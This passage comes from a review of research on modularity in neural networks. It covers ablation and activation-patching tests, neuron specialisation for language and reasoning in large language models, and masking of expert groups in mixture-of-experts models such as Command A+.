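| Suspect direction set to zero | 1.5 | −1.5 | 3 | 0 |
| Unit 2 alone set to zero | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

Replacing the value, a method called activation patching, changes the output exactly as if the input had been 7. Makelov and colleagues studied patching, but the third row shows that ablation can mislead in the same way. The suspect direction would pass both tests that Saha and colleagues applied, even though the network had been using only the third unit. A readout could recover the input from that direction, and removing the direction destroys the output.

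The remedy is to remove the part of the direction that has no connection to the output and repeat the intervention. In the example, this leaves only the dormant unit, and setting that unit to zero changes nothing. The controls with random maps and shuffled answers do not check for this, because they test whether any map would work, whereas the suspect direction does carry task information.

A real language model has produced the same pattern. The model had to complete a sentence with the right one of two names, and an intervention's effect was how much it reduced the model's preference for that name. According to *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026), patching a suspect direction in one layer reduced the preference by 46.7 per cent, while patching the whole layer increased it by 8 per cent. But even the direction that Makelov and colleagues accepted as genuine had a larger effect than patching the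 full activation at the same location, so a larger effect does not by itself prove an illusion.

Wu and colleagues replied that such effects can still be meaningful. They rejected the word "illusion", arguing that the effects reflect how networks spread information over many units and that ordinary patching of whole components can also produce them. This defence is reasonable for someone who only wants to turn an output off, since removing the suspect direction does that, but it is less help to someone who wants to know which part the network normally uses.

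The recurrent networks probably contain the separation. If dormant pathways could easily produce a dissociation, the search should have found some for the tasks that share computation, but it found almost none. It will remain uncertain how much of the 0.47 comes from the network's normal pathways until someone repeats the ablations without the disconnected parts.

### Images and sentences

Saha and colleagues also applied the three levels to larger vision and language models, but with weaker tests. They looked for separate subspaces for the content of an image and its artistic style, and for the meaning of a sentence and its grammar. They had no suitable pair of tasks to train these models on, so they used matched examples. The content subspace had to give similar representations to the same scene in different styles, and the style subspace to different scenes in the same style. For language,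 they used paraphrases for meaning, and sentences with the same grammar but different words for grammar.

They then checked which images or sentences lay close together in each subspace. For the vision model Swin-Base, the style ratio below is the share of same-style images among an image's 99 nearest neighbours in the style subspace, divided by the corresponding share in the content subspace. The content ratio is defined the same way, with style and content swapped. A ratio of 1 means no separation.

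| How the activity is divided | Style ratio | Content ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Reordered neurons | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Rotation | 7.2 | 2.6 |
| Linear map | 16.1 | 5.3 |

Most of the other vision models showed the same progression, but in the ResNet family even the linear map had very little effect. In the language model GPT-2 XL, reordering neurons separated nothing, but with a linear map, searches in the meaning subspace returned sentences with matching grammar only about 5 per cent as often as searches in the grammar subspace.

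Again, the method did not separate everything. With randomly shuffled labels, the ratios for Swin-Base fell back to about 1. The method also did not separate an image of a handwritten digit from the digit's category, which is correct because the image already determines the category.

Saha and colleagues write in their abstract that these functions dissociate "under subspace ablation", but they ablated subspaces only in the recurrent networks. For images and sentences, they tested retrieval. They list behavioural tests as a next step, such as checking whether removing the content subspace stops a model from recognising objects without affecting its judgements of texture.

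The direction that predicted motion but made no difference to accuracy shows why this matters. The forum post *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* argues more generally that researchers who analyse activity without looking at what the model later does with it cannot tell whether their divisions match the model's own. The retrieval results are good evidence that content and style can be read out separately, but no evidence yet that either can be removed without the other.

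### Separate weights for the same sum

Earlier researchers had looked for modules in the connections between neurons. In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) argued that neurons often only pass signals along, and that two functions can share neurons while using different weights. They froze a trained network's weights and learned a mask that kept or deleted each one, leaving only the weights needed for one function.

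They first trained networks to add or multiply two numbers, with the same inputs and outputs for both operations. The hidden layers used largely different weights for the two operations, as one would hope from a modular system. They then trained networks to add two separate pairs of numbers. The networks learned addition separately for each pair, although it would have been more sensible to learn it once and use it twice. In one type of recurrent network, deleting the weights for the first pair reduced accuracy on that pair to 2 per cent and left accuracy on the second at 100 per cent. Deleting the weights for the second pair reduced accuracy on that pair to 2 per cent and left accuracy on the first at 99 per cent.

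The double dissociation index for these figures would be 0.97, higher than for any network that Saha and colleagues tested, even though both modules do the same thing. A dissociation this strong shows that two abilities depend on separate parts, but the parts may differ only in where their inputs come from. Csordás and colleagues concluded that the location of inputs and outputs influenced sharing more than the similarity of the operations. This may explain why Driscoll and colleagues found so much reuse, since all their tasks used the same inputs and outputs.

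### How few connections are enough?

If modules don't reliably form by themselves, a designer could try to impose them by limiting the connections between two halves of a network. Béna and Goodman (2021), in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, tested this with two recurrent sub-networks of 100 neurons, each given an image of a different digit. The whole network had to output one of the digits if both were odd or both were even, and the other digit otherwise. The sub-networks therefore needed to exchange only whether their digits were odd or even, and each could specialise in its own image.

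Béna and Goodman varied the fraction *p* of the 10,000 possible connections in each direction. For this design, a standard measure of structural modularity is

Q = ½ × (1 − *p*) / (1 + *p*),

which ranges from 0 with every connection present to 0.5 with none. (This Q is unrelated to the matrix above.) They then measured specialisation in three ways: how well each half could identify each digit after they retrained its final layer, which half contained the weights needed for each digit, and how strongly its activity depended on each digit.

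| Connections in each direction | Q | Specialisation |
|---|---|---|
| About 1,800 | 0.35 | Little or none |
| About 1,100 | 0.40 | Begins to rise substantially on the weight measure only |
| About 100 | 0.49 | Begins to rise on the other two measures |

The halves could still be functionally entangled when more than four-fifths of the connections between them were missing. The insulation in Simon's building fixed how much heat could pass between rooms, but training can strengthen a network's few remaining connections until they carry far more information than the task requires. Béna and Goodman conclude that designers who want functional modules need either extremely narrow connections or another way to encourage specialisation.

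## The separation of language and reasoning inside large language models

Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, found that six large language models rely on largely different neurons for language and for three kinds of reasoning. They argue that the models have arrived at the same division as the human brain. The models show this separation even though they have nothing like the narrow connections that Béna and Goodman had to impose.

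### Four brain networks and 46 tasks

Neuroscientists have linked language and several kinds of reasoning to different networks of brain regions. The language network responds more to sentences than to lists of made-up words, and people with damage confined to it can often still do arithmetic and work out what others believe. The multiple demand network supports mathematics, logic and reading computer code. The theory of mind network supports reasoning about mental states, and the intuitive physics network supports predicting how objects behave.

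Han and colleagues assigned 46 tasks to these networks. Each task consists of hundreds or thousands of minimal pairs, each made up of two similar problems with different correct answers.

| Domain | Tasks | Example | Alternative version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 8 | The actresses… (stand) | The actress… (stands) |
| Formal reasoning | 20 | 86 + 15 = (101) | 86 + 16 = (102) |
| Physical reasoning | 9 | A rubber duck dropped in the bath (floats) | An iron chain dropped in a pool (sinks) |
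| Social reasoning | 9 | Ali just won the competition (joyful) | Ali just lost the competition (sad) |

The six models have between 24 and 123 billion parameters and come from the Mistral, Qwen, OLMo and Llama families. For each model, the researchers kept only the pairs where it answered both versions correctly, and dropped any task where it did so on fewer than 60 per cent of pairs. Guessing would get both versions right on 25 per cent of pairs.

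### Attribution patching

The neurons in this study are the hidden units in the feed-forward part of each layer, and each model has between 1.3 and 2.5 million of them. Activation patching could find the ones that matter for a sum, but testing one neuron at a time would take more than a million runs for every pair. Attribution patching estimates all these effects at once, from the activity on both versions and one calculation of gradients:

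score of neuron i = (zᵢ on the original − zᵢ on the alternative) × ∂L/∂zᵢ.

Here zᵢ is the neuron's activity, and L measures how strongly the model prefers the original answer, 101, to the alternative, 102. The gradient ∂L/∂zᵢ is the rate at which this preference changes with the neuron's activity. The three neurons below are invented.

| Neuron responds to | Activity on 86 + 15 | Activity on 86 + 16 | Gradient | Score |
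|---|---|---|---|---|
| A plus sign | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| A 5 at the end of the second number, with no effect on the answer | 3.0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| A total that ends in 1 | 1.8 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.2 |

Only the third neuron both distinguishes the two sums and influences the answer. The score predicts that swapping its activity would reduce the preference for 101 by 1.2. This is approximate because the gradient may change as the activity changes.

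Han and colleagues added up each neuron's scores over all the pairs in a task and kept the top 0.1 per cent of neurons, which is 1,311 in the smallest model and 2,523 in the largest. They measured the overlap between two tasks as the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in either set. The average overlap was 12.9 per cent for tasks in the same domain and 3.0 per cent for tasks in different domains.

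If two tasks have 2,000 important neurons each, the 12.9 per cent overlap within a domain means they share about 457, and the 3.0 per cent overlap across domains means they share about 117. Two tasks in the same domain therefore differ in more than three-quarters of their most important neurons. Tasks in different domains share many more neurons than expected by chance, since two random sets of 2,000 out of two million would have only about two in common. Some of this excess arises because the important neurons are concentrated in the same middle and late layers.

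A clustering program that used only the overlaps and was set to form four groups nearly reproduced the four domains. The agreement was 0.78, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is the level expected by chance. This is good evidence that the domains are not an arbitrary way to sort the tasks, though the program could not have produced a different number of groups.

### Replacing the neurons

The researchers also ran ablations to test what the neurons do, which overlap does not show. They took the top neurons for one task, ran the model on a different task, and set those neurons' activity to what it would have been on the alternative version of the second task. Across all 2,070 combinations, accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks belonged to the same domain and by 2.5 points when they did not.

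| Domain | Overlap within the domain | Overlap with other domains | Loss on other tasks in the domain | Loss on tasks in other domains | Loss when the neurons come from other domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Formal reasoning | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| Physical reasoning | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| Social reasoning | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 | 2.0 | 3.7 |

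Language is the most clearly distinct domain. Social reasoning is the weakest case, and its difference between domains was not statistically significant in either direction (p = 0.074 and 0.146). Formal reasoning has so many tasks that it accounts for 380 of the 580 combinations within a domain, so it dominates the average within-domain loss of 25.9 points. If each domain counted equally, that average would be about 19 points, still roughly eight times the loss across domains.

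These losses are large partly because the replaced neurons remain active and supply evidence for the wrong answer. In one model, Qwen2.5-32B, Han and colleagues also tried setting the neurons to their average activity or to zero.

| Domain | Loss with the alternative version's activity | Loss with average activity | Loss with zero activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 19.6 | 6.2 | 8.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.9 | 8.0 | 6.2 |
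| Physical reasoning | 14.9 | 1.8 | 3.7 |
| Social reasoning | 5.6 | 1.9 | 1.5 |

Setting one domain's neurons to zero lowered accuracy in the others by only 0.6 or 0.7 points, so the domains remain distinct. But silencing the top neurons for one social task would not remove social reasoning from this model, since it would lower accuracy on the other social tasks by only 1.5 points. The experiments show that a small set of neurons can steer one kind of answer without much effect on the others, but they provide much less evidence that any of the four abilities can be removed.

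Silencing more neurons does more damage but is less selective. When the top 5 per cent were silenced, using the alternative version's activity, Qwen2.5-32B lost 43.0 points within domains and 16.6 across them. Over all six models, the overlaps at this threshold were 14.1 and 10.2 per cent. Han and colleagues reply that specialisation is concentrated in the highest-ranked neurons and that larger sets inevitably overlap more. Both points are correct, but most of the model's ability evidently depends on neurons outside the specialised 0.1 per cent.

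Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues found a similar pattern in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025), a study of grammar. Ablating the 0.5 per cent of units most responsive to a grammatical phenomenon had an average effect of 5.3 per cent, compared with 1.0 per cent for random units. When they ablated 5 per cent of units, the effects were 15.2 and 12.7 per cent, so ablating random units was nearly as harmful.

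### What a minimal pair leaves out

The plus-sign neuron in the example scores zero, even though the model could not add without knowing that it had to. Anything that both versions of a problem share cancels out in the same way, including the instruction to answer and much of the grammar. A process used in all 46 tasks could therefore go undetected.

The main ablation may also miss neurons that social reasoning depends on. "Ali just won the competition" and "Ali just lost the competition" have the same grammar, so a neuron that parses the sentence may be equally active on both. Replacing its activation on one sentence with its activation on the other would then change nothing, which would suggest that social reasoning does not depend on the neuron even if it does.

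Setting neurons to zero avoids this problem, and zeroing the language neurons lowered scores in the other domains by only 0.7 points. However, the researchers had chosen those neurons using contrasts such as "stand" and "stands", and five of the eight language tasks depend on the difference between singular and plural. The result therefore shows that a model can reason without the neurons used to choose word forms, but not that it can reason without those used to understand sentences.

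Even within grammar, some tasks may have little in common. Kryvosheieva and colleagues found that different kinds of agreement, such as between subject and verb, rely on the same units. But *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) found no unified mechanism for negative polarity items, words such as "any" that usually need a negative context. One of the eight language tasks tests these words.

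The study also reveals little about planning or goals. Han and colleagues measured neurons only at the last token before the answer, so they did not measure what the model did while reading the question. None of the tasks requires an agent to carry out a plan over many steps or switch goals. Both versions of every problem share the goal of answering correctly, so comparing them cancels out that goal, as it does the plus sign.

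### Shared words and shared answers

Tasks in the same domain also tend to share vocabulary, such as words for people and feelings in social problems or objects and materials in physical ones. The researchers checked whether the wording of the questions alone would produce the same four groups. They tried four measures of similarity, from counts of shared words to SBERT, a network that represents the meaning of whole sentences. SBERT came closest to the four domains, with an agreement of 0.39 compared with 0.78 for the neurons.

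The researchers also found that tasks in the same domain shared more neurons than their wording would predict, under all four measures of wording. The remaining effect was much smaller with SBERT (a coefficient of 0.14) than with the other three measures (0.38 to 0.47), which suggests that similar meanings explain a good deal of the overlap. But a measure that captures meaning well also partly captures the domain itself, so this control may be too strict.

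Another control used GPT-2, an early language model with 124 million parameters. It answered both versions correctly in 77 per cent of the language pairs but only 3 to 9 per cent of the reasoning pairs. The reasoning scores are below chance because GPT-2 tended to choose the same answer for both versions. Its neurons were divided between language and everything else, but not clearly between the three kinds of reasoning. GPT-2 can represent the meanings of the words, so Han and colleagues conclude that the separation between kinds of reasoning depends on being able to solve the problems.

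This shows that the tasks and the method don't produce the four groups automatically. But GPT-2 is about 200 to 1,000 times smaller than the other models and presumably represents meanings less richly. Attribution patching also has little to detect in a model that barely distinguishes the two versions. A better comparison would be a model similar in size to the others that can interpret the questions but has not learned to solve them.

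The wording controls compared only the questions, but the answers also differ between domains. Thirteen of the 20 formal tasks have numerical answers, so two of these tasks could share neurons that help produce numbers even if the model solves them in different ways. This can't explain all the overlap, because four of the 13 spell the numbers out and the logic tasks have other kinds of answers. Still, Csordás and colleagues found that the location of inputs and outputs can matter more than the similarity of the operations. Researchers could test the effect of answer type by asking social questions with numerical answers, such as how many people in a story are angry.

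The comparison with the brain also relies on hypotheses about which brain networks many of the 46 tasks use because, as Han and colleagues acknowledge, nobody has scanned people's brains during those tasks. The clustering result shows that the models group the tasks roughly as hypothesized, but it doesn't show whether human brains do too. The researchers suggest using results from language models to predict the results of brain scans.

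### Earlier searches for language units

AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, had found language units with a different method, one neuroscientists developed for brain scans. They gave models 240 sentences and 240 strings of made-up words, and picked out the 1 per cent of units that responded most strongly to the sentences compared with the strings. When they switched these units off, all ten models became much worse at language. Mistral-7B, for example, continued "The quick brown fox" with "foxfool foolfoolfoolfool". With the same number of randomly chosen units switched off, it still completed the sentence correctly.

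They then looked for reasoning units by comparing hard arithmetic with easy arithmetic, and for social units by comparing stories about false beliefs with stories about outdated photographs. They found specialised reasoning units in only three of the ten models and specialised social units in only four. They used one benchmark for each ability, and none of the models had more than 13 billion parameters. A module can also be a subspace spread over many units, which this method would miss.

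AlKhamissi and colleagues concluded that language does not separate from other abilities in these models, because a model without its language units cannot understand a task posed in words. Han and colleagues found that replacing the language neurons they identified hardly affected reasoning. These results are compatible because the two studies selected different units. AlKhamissi and colleagues compared sentences with nonsense, which picks out whatever the model needs for reading, while Han and colleagues compared pairs like "stand" and "stands", which picks out a choice within grammar. The studies also differed in the number of units, and AlKhamissi and colleagues ablated units in each layer's output, which the next layer takes as input.

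The method used to rank neurons may matter as well. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) looked for separate Chinese and English neurons in 17 models. Ablating the Chinese neurons hurt Chinese more than English in all 17, but ablating the English neurons reliably hurt English more in only five. The results also changed with the measure used to rank neurons by importance. Han and colleagues varied the number of neurons and the type of ablation, but they always ranked neurons by attribution patching.

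*Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (2023) had drawn a broader distinction between formal competence, such as producing grammatical sentences, and functional competence, which includes reasoning and using knowledge. It argued that predicting the next word seemed insufficient for functional competence, and that models would need a modular organisation to use language as people do. In *Are Formal and Functional Linguistic Mechanisms Dissociated in Language Models?*, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2026) looked for this division inside trained models. According to Han and colleagues, that study found some separation, but its functional category combined abilities that the brain handles in different networks. The main advance of Han and colleagues' study is that it divides this category into formal, physical and social reasoning.

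### Why would training produce modules?

One theory in neuroscience is that specialisation saves energy. The human brain uses roughly a fifth of the body's energy, and a brain in which few neurons are active at once uses less. Training does not penalise a language model for having many active neurons. If language models become modular anyway, then modules can emerge without pressure to save energy.

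Han and colleagues suggest that modules reduce interference. Predicting the next word near the end of a detective novel may require deducing who had the opportunity, guessing at motives and judging whether a bullet could have come through the window. If the same neurons handled all of this, the signals for different tasks could get mixed up. During training, an update that improved the model's arithmetic might also damage its understanding of motives.

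This is plausible, but the study did not test it. The researchers examined the models only after training, so they did not observe whether interference fell as the neurons specialised. None of their tasks combined several kinds of reasoning as the detective novel does. Separate neurons are also not the only solution, since the recurrent networks with tanh kept their computations apart using perpendicular patterns across shared neurons.

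Han and colleagues compare the result to convergent evolution, as when bats and whales developed echolocation independently. But language models learn from text that people wrote, so they are not independent of human brains. People often write about arithmetic and about hurt feelings in different places and in different words, and a model could learn the division from this pattern. Finding the same four groups in a system that had learned without human text would be much stronger evidence that intelligent systems in general tend to develop them.

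### Divided by subject or by function

Soar and ACT-R use the same memories and control processes for every subject, so they have no separate module for physics or for other people's feelings. A Soar agent would use one set of rules to add 86 and 15 and another to infer that Ali is sad, but it would keep both sets in the same procedural memory.

Suppose researchers applied attribution patching to such an agent. Changing 15 to 16 would change which arithmetic facts and rules it used, so these would score highly. The procedure for selecting operators would work the same way for both sums, so it would score zero. The researchers would find groups of knowledge about arithmetic, objects and people, but miss the modules that Soar's designers built. The finding that language models divide their neurons by subject is therefore compatible with a shared working memory or control process, but not evidence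 for one.

The multiple demand network is the closest of the four to such a process. In people, it contributes to working memory and attention, and it becomes more active as many kinds of task get harder, including spatial and verbal ones. A counterpart in a language model should therefore help with difficult physical and social problems as well as arithmetic. Replacing the formal reasoning neurons lowered accuracy in the other domains by only 3.0 points, so these neurons seem more likely to hold specialised knowledge of mathematics, logic and code. A direct test would check whether the same neurons matter more for hard problems than for easy ones in every domain.

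## Expert groups in Command A+, where most apparent modules fail the test

The six language models that Han and colleagues studied run every neuron on every token (a word or part of a word), so the researchers had to search for any divisions. A mixture-of-experts model is already divided. Many of its layers contain parallel sub-networks called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. Companies build models this way so that they can hold far more knowledge without much more computation per token. The builders set the boundaries between experts but usually not their roles. ElKady, Radwan and Raza (2026), in *Mixture-of-Experts*, explain that any specialisation emerges through training rather than design, though some researchers train experts for particular roles.

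### How a router chooses experts

In each of these layers, a small component called the router gives every expert a score for the current token. It selects the K experts with the highest scores and ignores the rest. Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*, write the layer's output as

output = Σ αᵢ fᵢ(h), summed over the K selected experts,

where h is the token's current representation, fᵢ(h) is what expert i computes from it, and the weights αᵢ come from the scores. Each weight is proportional to e raised to the expert's score, and the weights add up to 1.

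The example below has four experts and K = 2. In the last row, a researcher has masked expert 1 by setting its score to minus infinity.

| | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Expert 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | −1.0 |
| Normal weight | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0 | 0 |
| Weight with expert 1 masked | 0 | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0 |

The token still passes through two experts, because expert 3 takes the free place. Masking therefore tests whether the remaining experts can replace the missing one.

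An engineer can log which experts processed a token and mask any of them without changing anything inside the others, which is why people expect experts to be modules. If the experts that process Arabic did little else, masking them would remove Arabic without affecting the rest of the model. However, developers often add a training penalty for using some experts much more than others, and Bandarkar, Yang and colleagues (2025) note in *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts* that this makes experts partly redundant.

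Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, make the best case for treating experts as units that people can understand. They had a language model describe hundreds of experts from the texts on which each expert's output was largest. One expert in OLMoE, a small model, closes brackets in the typesetting language LaTeX. A second language model could usually tell from these descriptions which new texts would activate an expert. They then had a language model write sentences to suit 30 of OLMoE's experts, and checked the sentences by hand. In most cases, the intended expert was among the eight in its layer that contributed most to the expected word. The router left an expert out 80 per cent of the time on sentences written for other experts.

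Herbst and colleagues conclude that experts specialise in narrow tasks rather than broad subjects such as biology. If so, a module for a whole subject or language would have to be a group of experts. They measured experts' contributions without removing any, so if one expert had been missing, another might have supplied the same word.

### Six groups, fixed in advance

*How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?* (Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria, 2026) tested groups of experts in Command A+ by masking them. The AI company Cohere released the model in May 2026. It has 218 billion parameters and uses 25 billion for each token. Each layer's router picks 8 of 128 experts, and one further expert processes every token. Cohere's *Model Card for Command A+* describes a model for multilingual and reasoning-heavy tasks, so Command A+ is a reasonable place to look for both kinds of module.

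The experiment had five steps:

1. The researchers ran labelled texts through the model and recorded how much of the routing each expert received on each kind of text.
2. For each of six abilities, they chose the 16 experts with the highest lift, which compares an expert's use on that kind of text with its use in general. The abilities were Arabic, Chinese, Spanish, mathematics, code and general reasoning. They fixed all six groups before masking any of them.
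3. They masked one group in every layer and measured the harm to its own ability and to others.
4. They did the same with about ten random groups of 16 experts. The harm to a group's own ability had to exceed the average harm from random groups by at least two standard deviations.
5. They required the worst harm to any other ability to be at most one-third of the harm to the group's own ability.

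Fixing the groups and the rule in advance matters because 128 experts can form so many groups of 16 that some would look selective by chance.

The main measure of harm was the increase in prediction loss, which measures how poorly the model predicts text. Masking the Arabic group raised the loss on Arabic text by 1.80 nats per token. Since e^1.80 is about 6, the model became as uncertain as if it were choosing among six times as many equally likely tokens (about 49 instead of 8).

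| Group masked | Harm to its own ability (95% interval) | Harm needed to beat random groups | One-third of own harm | Worst harm to another ability | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 1.80 (1.73–1.86) | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.43 (English) | Passes |
| Spanish | 1.29 (1.23–1.36) | 0.58 | 0.43 | 0.43 (Arabic) | Passes by 0.002 |
| Chinese | 0.63 (0.59–0.67) | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.37 (English) | Fails |
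| Mathematics | 0.37 (0.33–0.41) | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.08 (general reasoning) | Passes |
| Code | 0.49 (0.39–0.61) | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.17 (mathematics) | Fails by 0.009 |
| General reasoning | 0.10 (0.05–0.16) | 0.19 | – | – | Fails to beat random groups |

The Arabic, mathematics and Spanish groups pass, but Spanish passes very narrowly and code fails very narrowly. The one-third limit is also a convention. Only Arabic and mathematics would pass with a limit of one-quarter, while code would pass along with the current three if the limit were two-fifths.

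The test compares languages only with other languages, and skills only with other skills. Arabic's pass means that masking its experts has little effect on English, Spanish and Chinese, but it does not show how well the model can still do mathematics.

### Why only Arabic survives the confidence intervals

Salomone and colleagues also applied a stricter version of the rule, in which the upper confidence bound for the worst side effect must be below one-third of the lower confidence bound for the intended harm.

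Arabic passes because 0.43 is well below 0.58, which is one-third of 1.73. Spanish fails because even the central estimate of its side effect is above 0.41, one-third of 1.23. Code fails in the same way. For mathematics, the estimated side effect of 0.08 is below 0.11, one-third of 0.33, but it still fails because the uncertainty around the estimate extends past 0.11.

A group can fail this version of the test because its experts serve several abilities or because the data are too noisy. These figures therefore leave the mathematics group's selectivity unproven, but the Chinese group fails by a wide margin under both versions.

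Masking the Spanish group raised the loss on Arabic by 0.43 nats, which is within the range expected from masking 16 random experts, since only an increase above 0.64 would stand out. The result is therefore weak evidence that the two languages share specialized machinery. An engineer who wants to remove Spanish should still count the damage to Arabic, because Arabic gets worse whatever the reason. Masking the code group raised the loss on mathematics by 0.17 nats, which is slightly better evidence of sharing because it is just above the corresponding threshold of 0.15.

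### How the verdict changes with the text and the measure

The language figures in the table come from Wikipedia articles. The Spanish group had looked clearly selective on earlier passages from the translation dataset FLORES-200. The Spanish and Arabic groups share two experts, but the researchers did not test whether those two caused the harm to Arabic on the Wikipedia articles.

For skills, the choice of measure matters even more. Masking the mathematics group looked selective when the researchers measured how well the model predicted correct solutions. When they had the model solve problems instead, accuracy fell by 16 percentage points on mathematics and by 11 on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of general knowledge and reasoning, so the side effect was about two-thirds as large as the intended one. Salomone and colleagues suggest that mathematics and general reasoning share steps that a model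 needs for working out an answer but not for recognising a short answer. This is plausible, but the tests were small, and the drops amount to about four of the 25 mathematics questions and nine of the 80 MMLU-Pro questions.

Code showed a different mismatch, between predicting text and solving problems. Masking the code experts raised the prediction loss by 1.29 nats on the text of programming problems, the largest such effect for any skill, and by 0.62 nats on mathematics problems. Yet the model solved as many of 60 programming problems as before. Other experts may have compensated, or 60 problems may have been too few to reveal a small decline. Taken alone, the two measures would lead to opposite conclusions about whether the model needs these experts for code.

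Salomone and colleagues propose that the router can separate Arabic because Arabic has its own script and vocabulary, whereas skills share computations. But Chinese also has its own script and its group failed the test, and they acknowledge that they cannot explain why Arabic is special. Training data may be part of the answer. In *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026), further training on balanced Hebrew and English text shifted routing towards experts used for both languages, and in one model the language-specific experts almost disappeared. An Arabic module might also disappear if the model were retrained on a different mixture of languages.

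### Could the method have missed real modules?

A test that finds few modules might be bad at finding them, so Salomone and colleagues ran their method on Qwen3-30B-A3B, a smaller model that also picks 8 of 128 experts. Bandarkar and colleagues had found that this model's experts for languages other than English did not overlap with its experts for mathematics and medicine, when they counted an expert as specialised only if its use rose by at least 30 percentage points on the relevant text.

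The new method found a similar division. The groups for two languages overlapped by 0.60 on average, and those for a language and a task by 0.19, where 1 means identical groups. In Command A+, the corresponding figures were 0.49 and 0.40. These figures concern only the first two steps, mapping the routing and choosing groups. The paper reports no masking results for Qwen3-30B-A3B, so the control does not show that a known module would pass the one-third rule. The paper also lacks a negative control, a model known to have no modules, which would show how often the method finds modules by mistake.

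Another possible problem was that the researchers had used a compressed version of Command A+, which stores the experts' weights with only four bits each. Rounding might have blurred differences between experts. When they repeated the main tests at full precision, again only Arabic passed the strict rule, with a harm of 1.81 nats instead of 1.80, so compression does not explain the result. Spanish went from passing the ordinary rule by 0.002 to failing it by 0.015.

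The choice of groups is a more serious limitation. Each group appears to consist of the same 16 expert numbers in every layer. But expert 30 in one layer and expert 30 in the next are different networks that happen to share a number, so a group could contain many experts that have little to do with its ability. Choosing experts separately in each layer might reveal cleaner modules. The study also examined only one model in depth and did not test abilities such as using tools or refusing dangerous requests.

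### What happens when other researchers remove experts

Choosing groups by their routing assumes that heavily used experts matter most. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026) tested a version of this assumption in three models. At each of 200 places in a text, they removed whichever of the router's selected experts ranked highest on a statistic such as average use, then restored it, removed the lowest-ranked one and compared the damage. They tried four statistics in five layers of each model, and none of the 60 combinations reliably predicted which expert mattered more.

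Removing seven of the eight selected experts raised OLMoE's prediction error by less than 0.09 nats on average in the first ten layers, and by 0.43 nats in the last layer. The early layers are so redundant that almost any way of choosing experts to remove will look harmless there.

The routing map of Command A+ still has some use. Engmann and colleagues used statistics averaged over all kinds of text and removed experts from one layer at a time, at one place in the text. Lift instead compares different kinds of text, and masking a group in every layer lets small effects accumulate. Masking five of the six groups harmed the group's own ability more than masking random groups did. Lift was therefore usable for finding the experts an ability needs, though it poorly predicted whether those experts could serve that ability alone.

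In each layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B, Chen and colleagues picked the experts that the router used mainly for one language. They masked these experts in the early, middle or late layers and gave the model mathematics problems in eight languages. They measured accuracy and how consistently the model kept to the right language.

| Language | Accuracy, intact | Accuracy, early layers masked | Accuracy, late layers masked | Consistency, intact | Consistency, late layers masked |
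|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 54.8 | 6.8 | 20.4 | 90.8 | 85.6 |
| Bengali | 84.8 | 53.6 | 72.4 | 97.6 | 24.8 |
| French | 86.4 | 87.2 | 88.0 | 88.0 | 3.6 |
| Spanish | 92.8 | 92.4 | 91.2 | 95.6 | 90.4 |

Masking the Swahili experts in the early layers lowered the Swahili score by 48 points and the scores for the other seven languages by an average of 1.6. This is much more selective than anything in Command A+, although the average could hide a larger loss in one language, and the effect was not compared with that of masking random groups. Masking experts in the middle layers made little difference to most languages.

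Whether the late-layer experts for French count as a module again depends on the measure. Without them, the model still solves the problems but mixes languages in its answers, so they are essential for consistency but not for accuracy. Testing accuracy alone would not have revealed this module for producing French.

Studies also disagree about the experts that serve every subject. Masking up to 32 of the most widely shared experts in Command A+ lowered accuracy on MMLU-Pro by only about 11 points. *The Illusion of Specialization* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that in three other models, a "standing committee" of two to five experts per layer dominated the routing in every subject. Masking the committee in a single layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite, one of the three, reduced its score on a multiple-choice test from 39 per cent to between 3 and 12 per cent.

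The models differ in how much they rely on a few experts. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, three or four experts could receive more than 60 per cent of a layer's routing weight, while in Command A+ a similar share was spread over about 64 experts. Wang and colleagues did not mask random experts for comparison. In the worst case, the model answered 62 per cent of the questions but got only 3 per cent of all questions right, far fewer than it would have by guessing among four options. The mask may have disrupted how the model gave its answers as well as its reasoning.

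Removing single experts can have precise effects. *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026) used models with a specially designed router. After the words "The patient was diagnosed with a serious", removing one expert in one layer cut the probability of "brain" from 15.6 to 3.9 per cent. *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency* (2026) looked for the experts behind individual facts. Removing them made the model fail the relevant question significantly more often than removing random experts did, but far from always. Removal worked less well for facts the model could recall in more than 80 per cent of the languages tested, perhaps because the model stores such facts in several places.

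### Would the 46-task study pass the one-third rule?

Han and colleagues concluded that language models are modular, while Salomone and colleagues concluded that robust modules are rare in Command A+. Dividing the average loss in other domains by the loss within the domain puts the first study's results on the second study's scale. The ratios are all below one-third: 0.02 for language, 0.09 for formal reasoning, 0.26 for physical reasoning and 0.25 for social reasoning.

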